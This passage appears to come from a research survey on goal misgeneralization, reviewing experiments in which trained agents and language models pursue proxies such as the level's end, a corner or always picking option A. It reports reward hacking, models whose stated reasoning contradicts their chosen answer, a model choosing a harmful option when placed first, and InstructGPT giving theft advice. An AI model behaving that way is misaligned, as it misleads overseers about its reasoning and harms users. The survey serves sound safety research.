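A block world with varied starting columns meets both conditions, but an agent trained in it could still learn to push the block to the goal and so pass the test. The conditions therefore do not guarantee that an agent learns a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues describe them as quite weak, since almost every real-world problem requires varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. If the conditions were sufficient, nearly every capable agent would learn a wrong goal. Which strategy an agent learns depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others.

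### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

Langosco and colleagues contrast goal misgeneralization with capability failure, in which an agent does nothing sensible in new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected repeated penalties. It would usually have scored higher by doing nothing or moving at random.

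*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts how the world responds to actions and one that predicts how much reward follows. Improving the world model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

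To make the contrast precise, Langosco and colleagues need a test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. They adapt one from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, which treats a system as an agent if the best description of it is a function that it optimises, and as a device if the best description is a rule linking inputs to outputs. The test compares how well each kind of description predicts a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system did:

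$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first sum, the agent mixture, runs over possible reward functions $R$. Each contributes the probability that something pursuing it would produce the trajectory, multiplied by a prior weight $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The second sum, the device mixture, does the same for possible rules $d$. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

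$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20×20 grid world. The possible goals were the accessible squares, and the possible devices were rules that chose a move from the type of cell ahead and the last move. They compared four kinds of trajectory. A smaller negative log probability in the table means that the description fits better.

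| Trajectory | Negative log probability, agent | Negative log probability, device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

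The test identifies the incapable policy as a device, with odds of about 14 to 1. The misgeneralizing policy and the successful one have the same probability of being an agent under this test, so they can be distinguished only by the misgeneralizing policy's low reward.

### Limits of the definition

These were easy cases in which the trajectories came from scripts that imitated each kind of behaviour, not from a trained network. Langosco and colleagues say that for larger problems, a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes intractable. They also note that some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit naturally into either category.

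Whether behavior counts as goal misgeneralization can also depend on which devices are on the list. Suppose the goal is in column 2 and the agent pushes the block right seven times, from column 3 to column 10. At each step it could have pushed left, pushed right or waited. Suppose also that each of the ten columns has equal weight as a possible goal and that an agent makes no mistakes. Only the goal "column 10" predicts all seven pushes, so $p_{\text{agt}} = 0.1$. If the only devices are "always push left", "always push right" and "always wait", then $p_{\text{dev}} = 1/3$ and the probability of an agent is 0.23. If the devices are instead all the tables that assign an action to each column, only one table in 2,187 matches, and the probability of an agent rises above 0.99. The seven pushes therefore count as goal misgeneralization only with the second list.

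Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and present the probability as subjective. A system that follows walls may seem to be trying to avoid them, but their test classifies it as a device because a simple rule about turning at walls predicts its path better. They consider the thermostat borderline because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

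The definition doesn't specify what counts as a low reward either, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. With the goal in column 9, the wall strategy scores −1, which one researcher might call a failure and another a near miss.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines misgeneralisation without priors. An agent misgeneralises if its behaviour is close to optimal for both the intended reward and some other reward in training, but only for the other reward in the test. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because for any policy one can invent a reward that its behaviour maximises. An agent that memorised its route and then got stuck would also qualify. Prior weights protect against this by giving contrived rewards little weight.

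In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test. They count it as capable if a little extra training would be enough. They don't require the agent to represent a goal internally, and they allow several goals to fit the same behaviour. The capability requirement could change the diagnosis in the block world, where an agent trained with the goal at the right wall never needed to push a block left. If the goal is in column 2 and the agent would have to learn leftward pushing almost from scratch, its failure is a capability failure by their standard, even if it pushes the block to the right wall flawlessly. A test with the block in column 3 and the goal in column 7 avoids this problem, because the agent only has to stop pushing sooner.

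## Experiments in which the goal was moved

The block world is a thought experiment, but researchers have trained agents in several environments with the same structure. The reward is correct, some feature of the task stays fixed throughout training, and the test changes that feature. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a proxy-distinguishing shift, because few training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal but most levels after training do.

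### CoinRun and the invisible coin

Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained agents, using altered versions of games from the Procgen suite. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode.

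In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, choosing each action from the pixels of the current frame. In the test, the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as competently as before.

The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the end, so the variety did not separate reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. In the same way, varying the block world's width does not separate reaching the goal from reaching the right-hand wall if the goal always stays at that wall.

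This test is hard to score because an agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. If an agent that ignored coins would still hit 40% of them, a trained agent that collects 40% has shown no sign of looking for them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on where they went, but not enough to stop them from usually passing it.

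In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They averaged over ten seeds and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that they collected nearly all their coins by accident. In both experiments, most of the apparent partial success was luck, but the two teams disagree slightly about whether the agents responded to the coin at all. The teams used different networks and measures, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

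### Cheese, lines and gems

The maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues are closer to the block world, because the agent has to navigate in two dimensions to a goal it can see. In the original Procgen game, the agent is a mouse that looks for a piece of cheese at a random spot in a maze. During training, the researchers always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they put it in random places for the test, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese somewhere near the corner, rather than exactly in it, still relied on the corner to some extent.

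In both CoinRun and this maze, the agent had learned a place or a direction. A second maze experiment prevented this by placing the target, a yellow diagonal line, at random during training. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. It went to the gem in 89% of cases (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner.

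An agent with no preference would have chosen the gem about half the time, so this agent clearly preferred colour to shape. It is less clear that this was a mistake. In the cheese experiment, the designer's reward applies to the test unchanged, but a reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't determine what a yellow gem or a red line is worth. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. If the designer had wanted yellow things, the same behaviour would have been a success. The experiment is better evidence that training left the choice between colour and shape open, and that something other than the reward decided it, than it is evidence of a failure.

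### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also tested a proxy that was useful in training but not a perfect substitute for the goal. In Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Touching a key adds it to the agent's inventory. Touching a chest opens it and uses up a key, and only opening chests earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed that ratio.

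The agent had learned to collect keys. In the test it went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen.

The habit stopped helping because the number of chests an agent can open is limited by whichever is scarcer, keys or chests. With 4 keys and 8 chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest, so looking for keys is almost the whole task. With 8 keys and 4 chests, a fifth key is useless, and fetching it delays the reward from the remaining chests.

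This experiment belongs with regime change, even though no goal moves and the experimenters produced the change by altering an amount. The ratio of keys to chests was 0.5 in training and 2 in the test. The habit of collecting every key fails once keys outnumber chests, because an extra key then no longer leads to an extra reward. That is a change in how parts of the task are related. The test ratio was also outside the training range, but distance from that range doesn't explain the failure very well. With 9 keys and 10 chests, the ratio would also be outside the range, and collecting every key would still be the right thing to do.

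### A longer episode and a bad guide

The same reasoning applies to one of the new environments in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Monster Gridworld is a 14×14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

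Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" both worked well in training. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

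Episode length is a scale variable, and the test made it eight times longer. The extra steps did harm only because they gave the agent time to reach a situation with no monsters, where shields were no longer useful. The failure was partial, since the agents still ate some apples. Their behaviour fell between always preferring shields and having learned when to stop collecting them. Training had provided some evidence for distinguishing these two strategies, because the agents had occasionally earned points for eating apples but never for picking up a shield.

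All the experiments so far were designed to produce a failure. Shah and colleagues point out that such examples provide little evidence about how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. They describe the agent that follows an expert as an example found "in the wild", because another team had built it to study how agents learn from one another.

The correct order of the coloured spheres changed from episode to episode, and in training the expert bot could vanish partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone. No reward depended on staying near the bot, although part of the training made the network predict the bot's position.

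During training, the bot was always reliable. When Shah and colleagues substituted an unreliable bot, the agent kept following it to the wrong spheres, even though the agent observed its own past rewards and so had the information to detect the mistake within a single episode. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past the coin gets no signal that anything has gone wrong. The experiment with the unreliable bot shows that evidence of a change is not enough if training never gave the agent a reason to use it. Because every bot in training was right, an agent that checked the bot against its rewards did no better than one that didn't.

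### Language models

Language models can fail in the same way, even when the "training" is only a few worked examples in a prompt. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for the value of each before giving the answer.

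The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, Gopher usually asked the right number of questions. The prompt included the rule that the computer provides the value when all the variables are known, but with no unknowns Gopher still asked an unnecessary question. Given $6 + 2$, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had replied.

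Here too, going outside the range of the examples was not enough to cause a failure. The model did not fail with one or three unknowns, although both were outside that range. Asking a question first is the right way to begin whenever there is at least one unknown, so the model's habit of doing this failed only when there were none.

Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. This example is much weaker, because OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first. The model may have learned to give harmful answers because the training reward favoured them.

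In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school-level maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 of them. The models earned reward for choosing the right option and for using the required format. In one version of the training, the right answer was always option A. In a control version with the same questions and options, its position varied. The researchers then tested every model on 135 new questions with the answer positions shuffled.

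A model that always chose A would score about 25% on such a test. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, scored about 67% after the control training and chose A 33% of the time. After training in which A was always right, it scored about 26% and chose A 99% of the time. For the larger Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 82% to 31% and the share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. But the bigger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and seldom used the shortcut of choosing A. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1-8B was the largest Llama model in the experiment.

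The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and it showed that they could often still do the maths. In many wrong answers, the reasoning reached the correct number, but the model chose A anyway. In one case, the reasoning explicitly rejected option A before the model selected it. For Qwen2.5-3B, another language model acting as judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 66% of the test questions, compared with 6% after the control training. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, found this in only 19%, compared with none after the control training.

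The order of Mishra and colleagues' training stages may have encouraged the split. The models first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and in the last stage reasoning followed by a letter. By then they had had a lot of practice earning reward for A without reasoning first.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, computer science, logic, management and chemistry, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after the control training. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

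### A cue that moves to the wrong questions

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as an agent that could search the web and run Python code. They used 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which Python helps. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

In each training run, the researchers attached a cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cue was a line imitating a web index label, a tag marking the question as a reference, or an instruction about how to format the final answer. None of these affects whether a search is needed. But because the cue and the need for a search always appeared together, an agent could search because of either one and earn the same reward. To test the agents, the researchers compared results on maths problems with and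 without the cue, using problems from DeepMath, which also supplied the training problems, and from the easier GSM8K.

| Cue from training | Test problems | Searches without the cue | Searches with the cue | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
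| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 57.8% | 56.4% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 57.4% | 48.8% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 93.4% | 81.6% |

Agents trained without a cue searched at most 1.8 percentage points more often when one appeared, so the effect comes from training and not from the wording of the cue.

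The comparison with a moved goal is imperfect, as the accuracy columns show. The web-index label increased needless searches the most, by 39.2 points, but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, because the agent could ignore what it found and still solve the problem. The agent mostly lost time, which the reward did not measure, whereas an agent that pushes a block to the wrong place always loses reward. The reward was therefore correct if the designer wanted only correct answers, but incomplete if the designer also wanted the agent to avoid needless searches.

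The effect didn't appear with every tool. When Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming to the maths problems instead, and then moved those cues to factual questions, the agent ran little extra Python code. They explain the difference by what the agent had learned. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. An agent that has not learned when a tool helps earns little extra reward for using it, so it has little to associate with the cue.

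To check this, they swapped the cues. Search-like cues attached to the maths problems had no effect. Programming cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The effect seems to have been large only when the agent was learning the task and the cue suited the tool. This agrees with the condition that an agent must acquire real skills in training before it can misapply them. But the experiment had only two tools, so some other difference between searching and programming could also be responsible.

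### Lava that moves

Moving an obstacle is the same kind of test as moving the goal. The oldest of these experiments is the lava world described earlier, which comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small environments for studying safety problems. In the test, the bridge over the lava moves up or down by one cell while the goal stays in place.

After a million training steps, agents trained with the standard algorithms Rainbow and A2C averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test. Some ran straight at the lava, as an agent following its old route would. But others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which no sensible aim explains. The researchers describe the behaviour as erratic, and it looks more like capability failure than goal misgeneralization. This isn't surprising, because these agents had trained in a single layout, whereas the CoinRun agents had practised on enough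 different levels to keep their skills when the coin moved.

A text version of the same environment had a different outcome. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the grid to language models as rows of characters. Models with no training on the task did badly. GPT-5-mini averaged −34.12, against a best possible score of about 40, and in one episode it walked into the lava after misjudging whether it was level with the gap. The model had never practised on another layout, so this misreading of the grid can't be a case of a learned strategy failing because the layout changed.

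Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on the task. The models' training scores rose steadily, and their validation scores rose with them. Çağatan and Zhao call this the clearest success among the environments on which they trained the models. The results likely differ from those of 2017 because a language model already contains some information about grids and lava. In their tests of models without this training, the models identified the lava squares correctly from the symbols alone. An agent that can recognise lava anywhere depends less on a fixed route, so a policy trained on only one arrangement of a task won't necessarily fail when the arrangement changes.

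Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, used another version of the lava world to examine how a policy chose its actions. The policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. The tests checked what was in the 3×3 grid of squares the agent could see. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The policy solved this layout consistently.

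Marton read the tree and found that it had learned to keep an empty space on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned how to get around lava. In the training layout, following the wall was enough to reach the goal. When Marton placed both the goal and the lava at random, the agent got stuck, as had seemed likely from the tree. Neural-network policies also got stuck, but nobody could have predicted that by reading them. Because Marton moved the goal and the lava at the same time, we can't tell from this test which change did more harm.

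### Goals or reflexes

Marton presents this as a case of goal misgeneralization, but a rule for following walls is hard to describe as a goal. This raises the same doubt about the other experiments. People say that the CoinRun agent "wants to go right", but the network might simply respond to most frames by moving right and to certain shapes by jumping.

The CoinRun results can't rule out that the agent learned a collection of responses rather than a goal. An agent that always moved right without reacting to anything would soon die, so the behaviour is more than a single fixed response, but several responses together could be enough to produce it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other aims, such as heading for a tall wall, would also explain what they saw. They tested that alternative by letting the agent walk through the end wall, and it kept going right. This counts against the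 wall as its aim, but a reflex of moving right predicts the same thing.

The agent's behavior in the cheese maze is harder to explain as a reflex. The program that generates the mazes uses Kruskal's algorithm, which connects squares without creating loops, so there is only one route between any two squares. The route to the upper right corner often runs left or down for a while, so an agent that just preferred moving up and right would get caught in dead ends. An agent that followed the wall would eventually reach every square, but it would often come across the cheese and would have no particular tendency to go to the corner. Going to the corner in one unfamiliar maze after another requires choosing turns by where they lead. The same is true of the agent that went to the yellow gem, because the gem's position was different each time.

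The evidence from Keys and Chests is mixed. Finding keys in a new maze takes the same kind of skill, but an agent that aimed to own many keys would have no reason to chase the ones already in its inventory. That behaviour is better described as "move towards anything that looks like a key", which is closer to a reflex.

The models that learned to choose A are even further from having an aim. Mishra and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with A always the right answer, then gave it a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The model chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. The content of the options made no visible difference, so "choose A" fully describes the behaviour. These models could often work out the right answer, so they were not incompetent either. They were neither pursuing a wrong goal competently nor failing to do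 anything sensible.

The formal test that compares agents with devices doesn't settle the matter, because Langosco and colleagues did not apply it to their trained networks. Ngo and colleagues regard it as an open question how far networks trained without an explicit model of their environment plan towards internally represented goals. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* doesn't depend on the answer, so the gem-seeking agent can still meet it.

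A failure can count as distributional regime change whether the policy learned an aim or a reflex. The wall-following tree, the A-choosing models and the mouse that heads for the corner all failed because they relied on an arrangement that the test changed. The distinction affects how we describe what these policies learned, and it helps predict what they will do next. If someone blocked the mouse's usual way to the corner and opened another, an agent with an aim should take the new route, while one with a reflex would probably stay at the barrier.

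## What decides which strategy the agent learns

In the block world, pushing to the wall and pushing to the goal earn the same reward in training, so inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. They suggest that a proxy could be easier to learn if it depends on features that are simpler or that the network picks up readily. It could also be easier if it is denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often than the reward itself.

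Pushing to the wall is simpler because the agent can ignore the goal and always push right. Keys and Chests illustrates density, because early in training an agent probably finds many keys without then reaching a chest. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects for reproductive success but produced humans who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

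These ideas are hard to test after the fact, because one can describe whichever strategy an agent learned as the simple one. A better test is to measure what a network learns easily in some tasks and then predict what it will do in others.

### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agents have an actor and a critic, which share one image-processing network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. During training, the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic estimated.

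To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. In these maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though the coin may still have had some influence.

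In the test with the permeable end wall, the critic had learned to value the wall, and its estimate in a typical episode was highest just before it. The agent still ran through the wall every time it got there (n = 114). An actor that had learned to go where the critic's estimate was highest would have stopped at the wall, but this one had learned to move right.

The actor and critic may have learned different proxies because they had different tasks. The critic had to predict how close the reward was, and the wall is a good sign of that. The actor only had to choose actions, and moving right was useful almost everywhere. The training images never showed what lies beyond the wall, so the critic's lower estimates there may partly reflect unfamiliar images. Still, the same reward and levels produced two different proxies in a largely shared network. Even if the critic had learned to value the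 coin, the actor might not have pursued it.

### How earlier training affects later preferences

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such biases across many agents. Each agent moves through 8×8 mazes to reach a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, so there are twelve possible goals. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for every other step.

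The researchers trained one agent on each of the twelve goals for three million steps, with a new maze in every episode. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy for another three million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in all.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first over 100 episodes, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Adding the color green and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs. These agents had never had to choose between two objects, so they could easily have behaved erratically.

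Mostly, they did not. Suppose that for a given agent each object has a single score $V$, and the agent chooses object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

This assumption is demanding because it requires the odds to multiply. An agent that chooses $A$ over $B$ three times in four and $B$ over $C$ two times in three must choose $A$ over $C$ six times in seven. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure covers 298 agents, including 190 from further experiments in which a distractor object could also appear during training.

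The scores show that some features are more salient than others, meaning that agents more readily learn to pursue objects that have them. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the most salient feature and black the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

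Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it had not been rewarded for either feature in three million steps.

An old value can also interfere with learning a new one. When an agent had first trained on another red shape, training on a red cross mainly strengthened its preference for red. It came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that already heads for red things does well on the new goal immediately, so it has little to learn from the new shape. The training curves fit this explanation. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but it did not drop in some cases where the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

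### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients to explain these patterns. It predicts an agent's preferences from the sequence of goals the agent trained on. The model replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The first step is to describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has ones for "red" and "cross". The ten numbers that stand in for the agent form another list, $w$, and the value of an object is

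$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

The matrix $S$ determines how quickly each feature gains value, and how much learning about one feature affects the value of another.

The second step turns values into choices. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the probability that the agent reaches $a$ first is

$$\Pi(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1},$$

where the 1 represents reaching neither, an outcome with value zero.

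The third step simulates training. With only the goal in the maze, the probability of reaching it is $\Pi = e^{v}/(1 + e^{v})$. The simulation changes $w$ in 100 small steps, each of which moves in the direction that most increases

$$J = \Pi + \tau\, h(\Pi), \qquad h(\Pi) = -\Pi \log \Pi - (1 - \Pi) \log (1 - \Pi).$$

The first term is the chance of success. The second is largest when success and failure are equally likely, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The two terms balance when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, and learning then stops. If there is a second stage, it starts from the final $w$ of the first stage and uses the new goal.

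The last step is to fit $S$, $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$ so that the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. Together these are 57 numbers, shared by all agents. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so a goal's value stops rising at about 1.43, where the simulated agent reaches the goal about 81% of the time.

If each stage runs until learning stops, training on goal $g$ changes the value of a feature or object $f$ by

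$$\Delta v_f = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\right) \frac{\phi_f \cdot S S^{T} \phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot S S^{T} \phi_g}.$$

The first factor is how much value the goal still has to gain. The fraction measures how similar $f$ is to the goal, according to the fitted matrix. Putting Brown and Young's fitted numbers into this formula, with all values starting at zero for simplicity, gives these results:

| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Value of "diamond" |
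|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60, because the 0.80 for "red" outweighs the −0.20 for "cross". It needs only another 0.83 to reach 1.43, and part of that increase goes to "red", so "cross" ends at 0.36 instead of the 0.97 it would have reached without the earlier training. "Diamond" keeps nearly all its value because the second stage gives the agent almost no reason to change it. Reversing the order leaves "cross" at 0.82. Brown and Young observed such order effects when the two goals shared a feature.

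They note that this resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts the same kind of blocking. An animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

This table compares the model with simpler versions to show how much each part contributes. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect match.

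| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Model using only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Model using both stages but ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

Compared with uninformed guessing, the full model reduces error by about four fifths as much as the last row does, but the last row uses 7,152 fitted numbers and can't predict anything about an untested agent. The full model's error was almost as low, at 0.153, for training histories left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to one-stage agents had an error of 0.185 on two-stage agents, about half that of guessing. An agent's earlier training clearly matters, since ignoring it raises the error by a third. Accounting for the order of the stages improves predictions very little on average, though the order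 makes a large difference in particular cases.

The full model identified the preferred object 87.71% of the time, but only 79.03% of the time when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Leaving these out can't change which object the agent reached more often, so the drop presumably comes from pairs that no longer count as near-ties. An agent that reaches one object in 6% of episodes and the other in 2% shows little preference when all episodes are counted, but a three-to-one preference when the episodes that reached neither are left out. The lower figure is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.73%, which also comes from comparing two objects directly.

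### Colour against shape

Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape, whereas the 2022 maze agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. All of them were convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters across them, and all were trained with the same algorithm. Earlier work on convolutional networks had found a bias towards shape, so the 2022 result is more surprising.

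Part of the explanation is that the 2022 agent could hardly see shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the images to 64×64 pixels made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time, so in many tests the agent had no visible line to choose. In the largest mazes, visible objects were only one to four coloured pixels. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object was drawn in a 16×16-pixel square, enough to show its shape.

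Poor visibility can't be the whole explanation, though. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built 5×5 mazes with clearly visible shapes and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed. Most of these agents also preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

A network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the red grid went for the yellow gem because a green line hardly shows up in that grid, while agents relying on the green grid went for the green line. The apparent preference for colour over shape would then come from an arbitrary choice between two grids. They think the patterned backgrounds explain why red and green lines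 gave different results. The results were much more similar when they trained and tested agents on plain black backgrounds.

This explanation does not account for every result. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background could detect it in only one grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them to follow shape. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half of these agents went to the line and half to the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

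Whether an agent relies on colour or shape may also depend on the particular colour and shape. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the strength of a feature is 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Blue and red are thus stronger than the diamond. Black was also the colour of the maze walls, and agents trained on black goals relied on shape, which makes shape look stronger on average. An average over other pairings doesn't determine the result for the yellow gem and the red line.

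Chance also affects which strategy an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again varying only the seed, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Brown and Young trained one agent per training history, so any one agent's preferences could be due to chance, but their averages over many agents should be more reliable.

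### One goal or several

The evidence so far about what an agent learned comes mostly from its choices or its estimates of reward. Other researchers have examined the internals of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. During training, the cheese could appear anywhere in the 5×5 squares at the top right, so going to the corner was a good but imperfect proxy for reaching it.

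In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with a fork, where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so that is the accuracy of always guessing "cheese". A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because only the number of steps should matter to an agent that plans efficiently.

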